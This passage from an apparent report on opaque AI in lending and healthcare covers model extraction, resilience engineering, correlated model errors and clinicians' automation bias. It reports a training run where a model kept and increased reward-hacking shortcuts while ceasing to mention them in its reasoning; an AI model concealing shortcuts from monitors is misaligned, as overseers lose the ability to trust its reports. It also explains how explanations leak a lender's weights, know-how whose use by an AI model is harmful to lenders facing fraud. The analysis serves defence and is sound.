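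*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes a more practical proposal, listing the evidence that people need to contest a decision. They should be able to see and add to the data the lender used, learn whether equally good models would have decided differently, and try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. This would answer the questions that attribution leaves open, but it would also give outsiders query access to the model.

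### How queries and explanations give a model away

Model extraction, or copying a model through queries, can take very little effort. A linear model with 20 features has 20 weights and a constant, so an attacker can calculate all 21 values with school algebra from 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores. Tramèr and colleagues applied this and related methods to commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They needed 1,150 queries and less than 11 minutes to copy a decision tree trained on German credit records. Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly, but an attacker can still train an imitation on their outputs.

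Explanations can make this faster. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight. If an attacker gets explanations for two applicants who differ in every feature, subtracting one Shapley value from the other removes the average, and dividing by the difference in xᵢ gives the weight. Two explained queries thus reveal as much as 21 unexplained ones. An explanation based on gradients needs only one, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights.

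A real applicant gets much less information than this. A yes-or-no decision with four reasons in words contains no exact numbers, and few people can apply for hundreds of loans. Even so, about 10 yes-or-no answers are enough to find the income at which a decision changes, to within $100 in a range of $100,000, if each query halves the remaining range. A counterfactual explanation reveals that income in one query. The greater danger is probably a broker or comparison website with automated access, or a criminal who has taken over its account.

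A fraudster with a copy of a lender's model can adjust an invented application until the copy approves it and then submit it once, instead of sending the lender many suspicious applications. The lender can make its model harder to copy by rounding scores, limiting queries and watching for long series of nearly identical applications. Checking the inputs helps more, because knowing exactly how much income counts is of little use to a fraudster if an employer has to confirm the figure.

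An attacker can also use queries to learn about the people in the training data. Models tend to make predictions with higher confidence on examples they were trained on than on new ones, so unusually high confidence suggests that a record was in the training set. In a typical membership inference attack, the attacker trains several imitation models on data they control, compares those models' outputs for training records and new ones, and looks for the same pattern in the target model's outputs.

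*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) found that gradient-based explanations can leak significant information about individual training records, because they reveal how close a person is to the model's decision boundary. Explanations by example, such as showing an applicant the most similar past customers, are riskier because they can disclose the records themselves. The Vienna expert's list of scores raised a related problem, because checking CK's explanation might have exposed other people's data. The judges' solution of showing sensitive material only to an authority or court deals with both risks.

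### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid post-hoc explanations. She makes the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation always agreed with the model, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about some applicants, and they have no way of knowing. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, so it needs no separate explanation.

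Rudin argues that interpretable models are rarely less accurate than opaque ones on tables of meaningful data such as credit records, although this is the usual objection to them. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. Her team tested the idea in a 2018 contest run by FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores. FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team built an interpretable model instead. It sorted 23 features into ten groups, such as the applicant's record of late payments, gave each group its own score, and combined the ten scores into an overall risk. It was about as accurate as the neural networks the team compared it with.

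A broader comparison is less favourable to simple models. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets. Several complex methods predicted better than logistic regression, the industry's standard linear model. The researchers recommended random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as the benchmark for future studies. The two results are compatible, because some readable models predict better than logistic regression. Rudin's model allowed each feature's effect to follow a curve, which an ordinary linear model cannot do.

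Small differences in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. If a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and a better model cuts the default rate from 5% to 4.8%, it avoids 200 defaults, which saves $1 million a year if each default loses $5,000. A lender might reasonably accept some opacity for that sum, but it should first measure the gain against a well-built interpretable model. The case for simple models is much weaker for photographs, speech and free text, because a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself and neural networks are far more accurate.

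People also don't always notice errors in a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had volunteers predict the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. A bank that adopts a readable model still needs somebody whose job is to look for errors.

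An interpretable credit model is easier to repair but easier to copy, as the 21 queries show. Copying matters less in lending than in most fields. FICO publishes roughly how much each part of its score counts, with payment history at 35%, and a borrower who responds by paying bills on time becomes a safer customer.

### Models that write their own reasons

A lender could use a language model to assess an application and draft the refusal letter. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reasons in ordinary sentences are much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. But the model produces these reasons the same way it produces any other text, and they may not describe the computation that led to the decision. In the surgical-video tests, false text on the screen corrupted both the written reasoning and the verdict.

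Training can widen the gap between the two. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, a model sometimes learns shortcuts that earn a high grade without properly doing the task. Google penalised such shortcuts, but mistakenly applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

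The model learned to mention shortcuts less often but kept taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the true number, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

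Reading the reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts even at the end, so it was worthwhile. But anyone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. The announcement *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

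Changes in how models work could also make written reasoning less informative. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the work happens where nobody can read it. According to the report, this had not so far caused a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model.

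A lender could repeat Google's mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose its language model sometimes cites an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal, and the lender, worried about discrimination, trains it to stop. The model might learn to ignore postcodes, or it might only learn not to mention them. The refusal letters would look the same either way. To check, the lender could take several hundred past applications, make copies with only the postcodes changed, and run the originals and copies several times each, since a language model's answers vary between runs. If approvals rise or fall with the postcode, the letters are leaving out a real reason.

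## Resilience engineering and what it asks of an opaque model

A search of a model's parameters can miss a backdoor, and a refusal letter can leave out the real reason for a decision. An organisation that relies on an opaque model therefore also needs a way to cope when the model goes wrong without warning. Resilience engineering studies how people and organisations cope with surprises. It began with spacecraft, aircraft and hospitals, and much of its advice works even if nobody understands the part that failed.

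### From the Columbia accident to a new field

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which led the official inquiry, expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA but found overconfident managers who relied more on layers of regulations than on the fundamentals of safety.

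David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, was one of the board's advisers. He helped found resilience engineering in the early 2000s in response to this and other NASA accidents, according to Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). In *How to design a safety organization* (2012), Woods describes how such accidents develop. People under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" cut safety work first, because nothing bad happens straight away. Signs of growing danger reach different teams, and nobody puts them together. By the time an accident happens, the organisation has usually been vulnerable for years.

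Congressional staff asked Woods how NASA could design a safety office that would notice such drift. He answered that the office must be independent enough to question senior managers, but also involved in everyday decisions and well informed about how people really work. He admitted that these requirements conflict. An office that only raises objections soon annoys managers, and they learn to work around it. Woods would give the office its own budget and leaders from outside the normal chain of command. A hospital could apply the same idea by letting someone switch off an AI model without asking the manager whose waiting-time targets depend on it.

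### Four meanings of resilience

In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), Woods called resilience "hyper-popular" and sorted its many uses into four concepts. The table applies them to a hospital whose triage model, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, starts giving wrong scores. Three of the definitions follow Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, an article for military readers.

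| Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to the previous way of working | Engineers restore last week's model and the queue clears by morning |
| Robustness | Continuing to work as intended | The model ignores a known trick in referral letters |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to meet demands beyond the usual limits | Nurses borrow staff from a ward and phone the referring doctors |
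| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt as conditions change | The hospital can still change its model or supplier in ten years' time |

Woods mostly uses "resilience" to mean graceful extensibility, which he treats as the opposite of brittleness. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* defines brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its limits. The collapse often follows saturation, when the system has used up its capacity to respond.

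Suppose two triage nurses each need three minutes per patient with the model's score and five minutes without it. Together they can see 40 patients an hour with the score and 24 without. If the model fails on a quiet afternoon with 15 arrivals an hour, the nurses can keep up, but on a night with 30 arrivals an hour, the queue grows by six patients every hour until help comes.

Now suppose the hospital keeps only one nurse on quiet afternoons because the score saves time. She can see 20 patients an hour with the score but only 12 without it, so if the score fails, the queue grows by three an hour even on those afternoons. This illustrates a trade-off that Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, considers fundamental: making a system more efficient under normal conditions tends to make it more brittle when something unexpected happens.

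### Four abilities, applied to a triage model

Erik Hollnagel, who edited an early book on the subject with Woods and Nancy Leveson, treats resilience as something an organisation does rather than something it has. His *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010) divides it into four abilities: responding to what is happening, monitoring what could soon cause trouble, learning from what has happened, and anticipating what might happen later. He wrote about organisations in general, but each ability suggests a practical step a hospital could take with its triage model.

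To respond well, an organisation must notice a problem, judge that it matters, know what to do and have the resources to do it. For the triage model, this means the hospital needs to rehearse a shutdown. It decides in advance who can order one and on what evidence, then switches the model off. A rehearsal can reveal problems that a written plan misses, such as bed-booking software that keeps using the last scores it received. It also shows whether nurses can take over and for how long, a limit that financial regulators would call an impact tolerance. A rehearsal on a quiet afternoon proves little, because two nurses can manage 15 patients an hour without the model but not 30. The hospital should also rehearse on a busy shift, with extra staff standing by.

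Monitoring is harder with an opaque model. Hollnagel wants organisations to watch leading indicators, which are signs that appear before trouble. He warns that people who don't understand how the organisation works tend to choose these indicators from spurious correlations. Staff who can't follow the model's workings can't derive warning signs from them, but they can use their knowledge of triage. For example, a senior nurse could rank 20 random patients a day without seeing the model's scores, then compare her ranking with the model's. If she normally disagrees with the model about 10% of patients, the hospital should expect around 14 disagreements a week. A week with 28 would be very unlikely by chance.

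This check needs no knowledge of the model. It can also reveal silent degradation, in which a model's decisions get worse while the service still looks healthy. An attack can cause this, but models also deteriorate because the world changes and new data no longer resemble the old, as Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*.

Random checks are much weaker against a careful attacker. If the attacker manipulates one referral letter a day in a department that sees 300 patients, the nurse has a 1 in 15 chance of checking each manipulated letter. Over a month, she would probably check at least one, but it would be hard to spot among about 60 ordinary disagreements.

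Learning requires an incident review. Hollnagel points out that people learn best from events that are frequent and fairly similar, and attacks on a hospital's model will probably be neither. The hospital can get more practice by also reviewing cases that went well, such as when a nurse correctly overruled a score. Woods recommends studying well-handled surprises for the same reason. He also describes internet companies' blameless post-mortems, which look for ways to improve the system instead of somebody to punish. A nurse who fears punishment is less likely to report that she followed a bad score.

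Reviewers can investigate an opaque model's error by rerunning the case with parts of the input removed, since they can't find the faulty step by reading the model. If a patient's urgency score drops sharply without the referral letter, the letter caused the high score. This works only if the hospital has kept the exact input and can still run the same version of the model. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI no longer had it available. After a repair, the hospital can rerun old incidents to check that the repair has had some effect.

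Hollnagel thinks very few organisations put serious effort into anticipation. For a triage model, a good way to start is an adversarial exercise, in which a red team tries to move invented patients up or down the queue. Woods's favourite example is NASA's Mission Control, whose staff constantly practised handling anomalies. This taught them to work together on unfamiliar failures, even though they did not expect to meet the exact ones they had practised. A red team should likewise change its methods each time, perhaps hiding an instruction in a letter one month and slowing the model down the next. The hospital should record how long staff took to notice and whom they called, as well as whether the attack worked.

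### Where Tallam's proposals stay general

Tallam also calls for resilience and covers much of the same ground. Her paper recommends fail-safes, backups, ways to contain a fault, regular audits, and "adaptive licensing", under which regulators would periodically re-approve AI systems. These are sensible aims, but an organisation would struggle to carry them out from the paper alone, because it does not specify what should take over from a failed model or how quickly, how often regulators should renew a licence, or what result should make them refuse.

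The most concrete proposal is for hospitals to run quarterly security audits of radiology AI, including simulated attacks. This is close to the adversarial exercise above and would clearly improve on a single test before purchase. However, even if every audit caught every fault, a fault that appeared at a random time would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average. Hospitals therefore need some form of daily monitoring as well as audits.

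### Automation that hides other automation

Woods has recently applied his ideas to software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. In the slides of a talk, *Risks Out-of-Control*, Woods (2025) repeats a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation in its model of the world, but it can't detect when the real situation is different. Woods adds that the more authority people give these machines, the more damage such a mismatch can do.

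His main evidence is a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. In some cases, one automated system compensated for another's fault, which hid the fault from the crew and left the aircraft in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Some systems counteracted the pilots' attempts to regain control. False alarms prompted the wrong actions, and too many alarms at once hid the important ones. The crews were central to resolving these problems by changing which systems were in control, often with little time and unclear information.

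A hospital could create the same problem by adding a program that corrects odd triage scores before nurses see them. The nurses would get more plausible scores but lose an early sign that the model was failing. It would be safer to show them both the original and corrected scores, or at least to count the corrections and raise an alarm if the number jumps.

The re-analysis can't show how often automation prevents accidents, because it covers only flights on which something went wrong. Most cockpit software follows rules that engineers wrote and can read. The crews' confusion came largely from how the systems interacted, so replacing an opaque model with several readable ones would not necessarily prevent it. A hospital can't count on explanations to help either. Woods's slides mention research in which AI assistance helped or harmed people's work depending on the difficulty of the problem,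 and explanations did not improve their joint performance with the AI.

### What a second or third model is worth

Engineers often protect against failure with redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the job. With AI, the simplest version is to ask three models the same yes-or-no question and take the majority answer. Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

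3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%, so the vote removes roughly six out of seven errors. If the models share every error, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time and the hospital has paid for two extra models for nothing. If half of each model's errors are common to all three and the other half are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time.

Real models share many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open language models from five families on true and false claims. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

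p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 5% and no correlation, both models accept 0.25% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the models' written answers, the figure is 1.4%, nearly six times as high.

Buying the second model from a different developer helped less than one might expect. The researchers also used linear probes to judge the claims from the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. As the formula shows, a less accurate second model can cancel out the benefit of a lower correlation.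 Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers and 9.1% according to the probes, but only because the probes were more accurate, not because the models' errors were more independent.

Models have also shared errors in tests on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user would not know which one to trust. The vote may have done badly partly because it weighted weak and strong models equally.

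In a smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the three Claude models. The models also tended to be confident in these shared mistakes, so a hospital could not rely on hesitant answers to detect them.

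*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Part of the correlation also comes from the questions rather than the models, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

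Adding more models soon stops helping. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula for the number of effective votes from n judges with equally correlated errors is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two votes, and even a thousand would be worth less than 2.3.

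These studies measured ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can look for inputs that fool all the models at once, and transfer makes this easier. A backup also needs to rely on different information. In the cancer-image tests, a second copy of the model failed as a safeguard because it read the same hidden text as the first. For triage, a useful backup might be a simple rule that anyone with a dangerously low oxygen level is urgent, whatever the model's score, because writing a letter cannot change an oxygen reading. The rule would not stop a healthy patient from jumping the queue, but it could keep some very sick patients from being sent to the back.

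Separate models may also depend on the same infrastructure. Woods cites an outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, which spread to many services with no obvious connection to one another. Three models in the same data centre could all become unavailable at once, even if they make different errors.

A hospital can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It missed the rest because the models had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected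 the true one. A hospital can run this check every day, but passing it is weak evidence that a model is right.

### An attempt to measure resilience

Hollnagel argues that no single number can represent resilience. He instead proposes a set of questions about each ability, with ratings from "excellent" to "missing". They include how quickly the organisation can respond, how long it can keep the response going, and how it knows that its indicators are valid. Hollnagel later added in *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (2020) that the questions should be tailored to the organisation and lead directly to improvements. The ratings still depend on judgement, so two assessors might rate the same hospital differently.

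*Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, 2026) proposes a way to measure resilience with a single number. It rates the damage to each part of a system from 0 (fully working) to 1 (completely failed). The "resilience capacity" is the set of all combinations of damage under which the system still meets every requirement. The score is the volume of that set as a share of all possible combinations.

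For example, a factory with two machines that can each make 100 parts a week can meet an order for 100 parts as long as the machines' damage ratings add up to no more than 1. On a square with one rating along each side, these combinations fill the triangle below the diagonal, so the score is 0.5. If the order rises to 120 parts, the ratings can add up to no more than 0.8, and the score falls to 0.8² / 2, or 0.32.

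The researchers tested the method on a model of a production line with about 110 machines and 40 types of part. Even if each machine could only be working or broken, there would be more than 10³³ combinations, far too many to check. They therefore trained a classifier to predict which combinations the line could tolerate, and used simulations to check the ones it was least sure about. After 2,561 checks, the classifier was correct on 90% of test cases, compared with 71% for a simpler method based on random sampling. Managers could use the classifier to forecast when wear will make the line miss its targets, and then move work between machines before that happens.

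The score is less useful against an attacker, because it gives equal weight to every combination of damage. Suppose a second factory needs 50 parts that only its first machine can make. It can tolerate any damage to the other machine but no more than 0.5 to the first, so it also scores 0.5. The factory with the order for 100 parts can still deliver after losing either machine completely, but an attacker can stop the second factory by breaking its first machine.

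Matei and Zhenirovskyy's method also assumes that a system that can tolerate some amount of damage can tolerate any smaller amount. This is reasonable for worn machine tools but can be false for an opaque model. If a triage model gave every patient an absurd score, nurses would notice within minutes and stop using it. A model that is wrong about one patient in 20 could stay in use for months and do far more harm. To apply the method to a hospital, someone would also have to list the possible kinds of damage and simulate the whole department, so the score would leave out the surprises that Woods cares about most.

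### Vagueness, hindsight and opponents who adapt

Because "resilience" has four meanings, it is easy to claim success. A supplier whose model passes a standard robustness test can call it resilient, although the test does not measure how a hospital would cope without the model. Hollnagel's account of safety is also partly circular, because he defines resilience as the ability to keep operating under expected and unexpected conditions, then argues that a resilient organisation must be safe. This is true by definition, but does not help anybody recognise such an organisation in advance. It is best to replace "resilient" with a specific claim that can turn out to be false, such as "this department can triage 30 patients an hour for four hours without the model".

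Specific predictions also help with the problem of hindsight, which makes it easy to call an organisation resilient because it survived and brittle because it failed. When CAIB published its findings, Woods warned that hindsight bias might lead people to misread them, according to Ohio State University's *"Hindsight Bias" Could Hide Real Lessons Of Columbia Accident Report, Expert Says* (2003). Yet much of his own evidence comes from case studies of organisations that had already adapted or failed. These can suggest what matters, but a fairer test would rate many hospitals first and then see which ones coped best with later failures. Rehearsals offer a small version of this test, because staff can predict the result beforehand.

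People who trust a fallback could also become reckless. A guide from the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC, 2018) lists as a possible drawback of resilience that it may not discourage inappropriate risk-taking. For example, a hospital that trusts its nurses to catch mistakes might accept a cheaper, less reliable model. The hospital can guard against this by requiring the model to pass the same tests whether or not there is a fallback.

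The most important security objection to resilience engineering is that it grew out of accidents, such as the foam strike on NASA's space shuttle, whereas an attacker can study a hospital's procedures and aim for a weak spot. If the hospital always switches off its model after a certain number of strange scores, someone who wants to cause delays can trigger the rehearsed shutdown by producing that number on the busiest night of the year. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the exact threshold secret and by preparing smaller steps, such as ignoring referral letters while still using vital signs.

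Resilience research pays some attention to opponents. Woods draws on studies of armies that adapted to surprises on the battlefield, and cites ransomware as an example of people turning a new technology to their own ends. Eigner and colleagues summarise NIST's definitions of resilience, which explicitly include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. These definitions cover preparing for an attack, keeping essential functions going during it, perhaps at a lower standard, and recovering fully in time.

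NIST's work on cyber-resiliency engineering goes further and assumes that the attacker is already inside the system. The hospital should therefore plan as if an attacker controlled the triage model's scores. The model should not be able to change patients' records or book beds by itself, and the nurse should choose which patients to check in a way that an intruder can't predict. The hospital should also keep a clean copy of the model so that it can quickly replace an altered one. But if the supplier delivered the model with a backdoor, the saved copy contains it too. Restoring that copy would let the attacker back in, and because the engineers can't read the model, they might not find out until the next attack.

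## Healthcare: clinicians as the fallback when a model fails

When a hospital's model fails, a clinician usually has to do its work while engineers look for a clean copy. The clinician is often also responsible for catching the model's mistakes in ordinary use. They have to notice that an answer is wrong, and still have the skill and time to do the task unaided.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems, even when other evidence contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports an early experiment with radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave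 the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment included no readings without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the suggestions were wrong far more often than in real systems. No patient's care depended on the ratings, either. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

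A smaller study that Sánchez reviews also included unaided readings. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at these cancers when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result matters for security because an attacker who hides a tumour from a model causes the same kind of error, a missing prompt.

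Experience sometimes protects readers from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries). On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

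Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

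The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The course didn't prevent this loss, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. If doctors overrule a model at random, they will reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

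Automation bias seems to depend more on how hard an answer is to check than on the model's opacity. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors interpreted chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human expert. Inaccurate advice reduced their accuracy in both cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. An endoscopist can check a box drawn around a polyp by looking inside it, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as making one.

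Individual clinicians can't detect some failures, which show up only when someone collects the results and counts the errors. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. As Sánchez notes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's performance across a whole hospital.

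### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

The largest of these trials provides some evidence that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

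Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, not with the plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's wrong answer in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the ranked list, they gave its wrong first choice in 80.0%. These percentages rest on few cases, because the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format. Some radiologists might also have made the same mistake without the model.

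Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They argue that this removes the cases where help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still showed a benefit from the reasoning.

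However, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that although lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors with rare blood diseases, biased answers from the model greatly reduced this benefit. Adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. In a real attack the reasoning could also be wrong, as happened when false text appeared on surgical video, so a hospital should not count on explanations to expose tampering.

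### Keeping the skill

A clinician who notices a fault in the model still has to do the job without it. The best-known evidence that AI might erode the ability to work unaided is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight polyps in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

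The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

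The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients examined without AI had come in. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The largest drop was at the centre with the highest initial rate, which would be expected if that rate was partly due to luck.

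The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI before its introduction, although this difference was not statistically significant. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish system helped at all, something else must have lowered detection in the examinations with AI too. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the AI was on or off. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

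Later research has not confirmed a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
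|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. However, the results don't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors would also have improved with practice over their two years or so in the study, which could hide some loss of skill.

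The two studies also measured different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once AI is withdrawn. That would be little help to a hospital whose model fails suddenly, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI.

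AI might even help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between them could explain the result.

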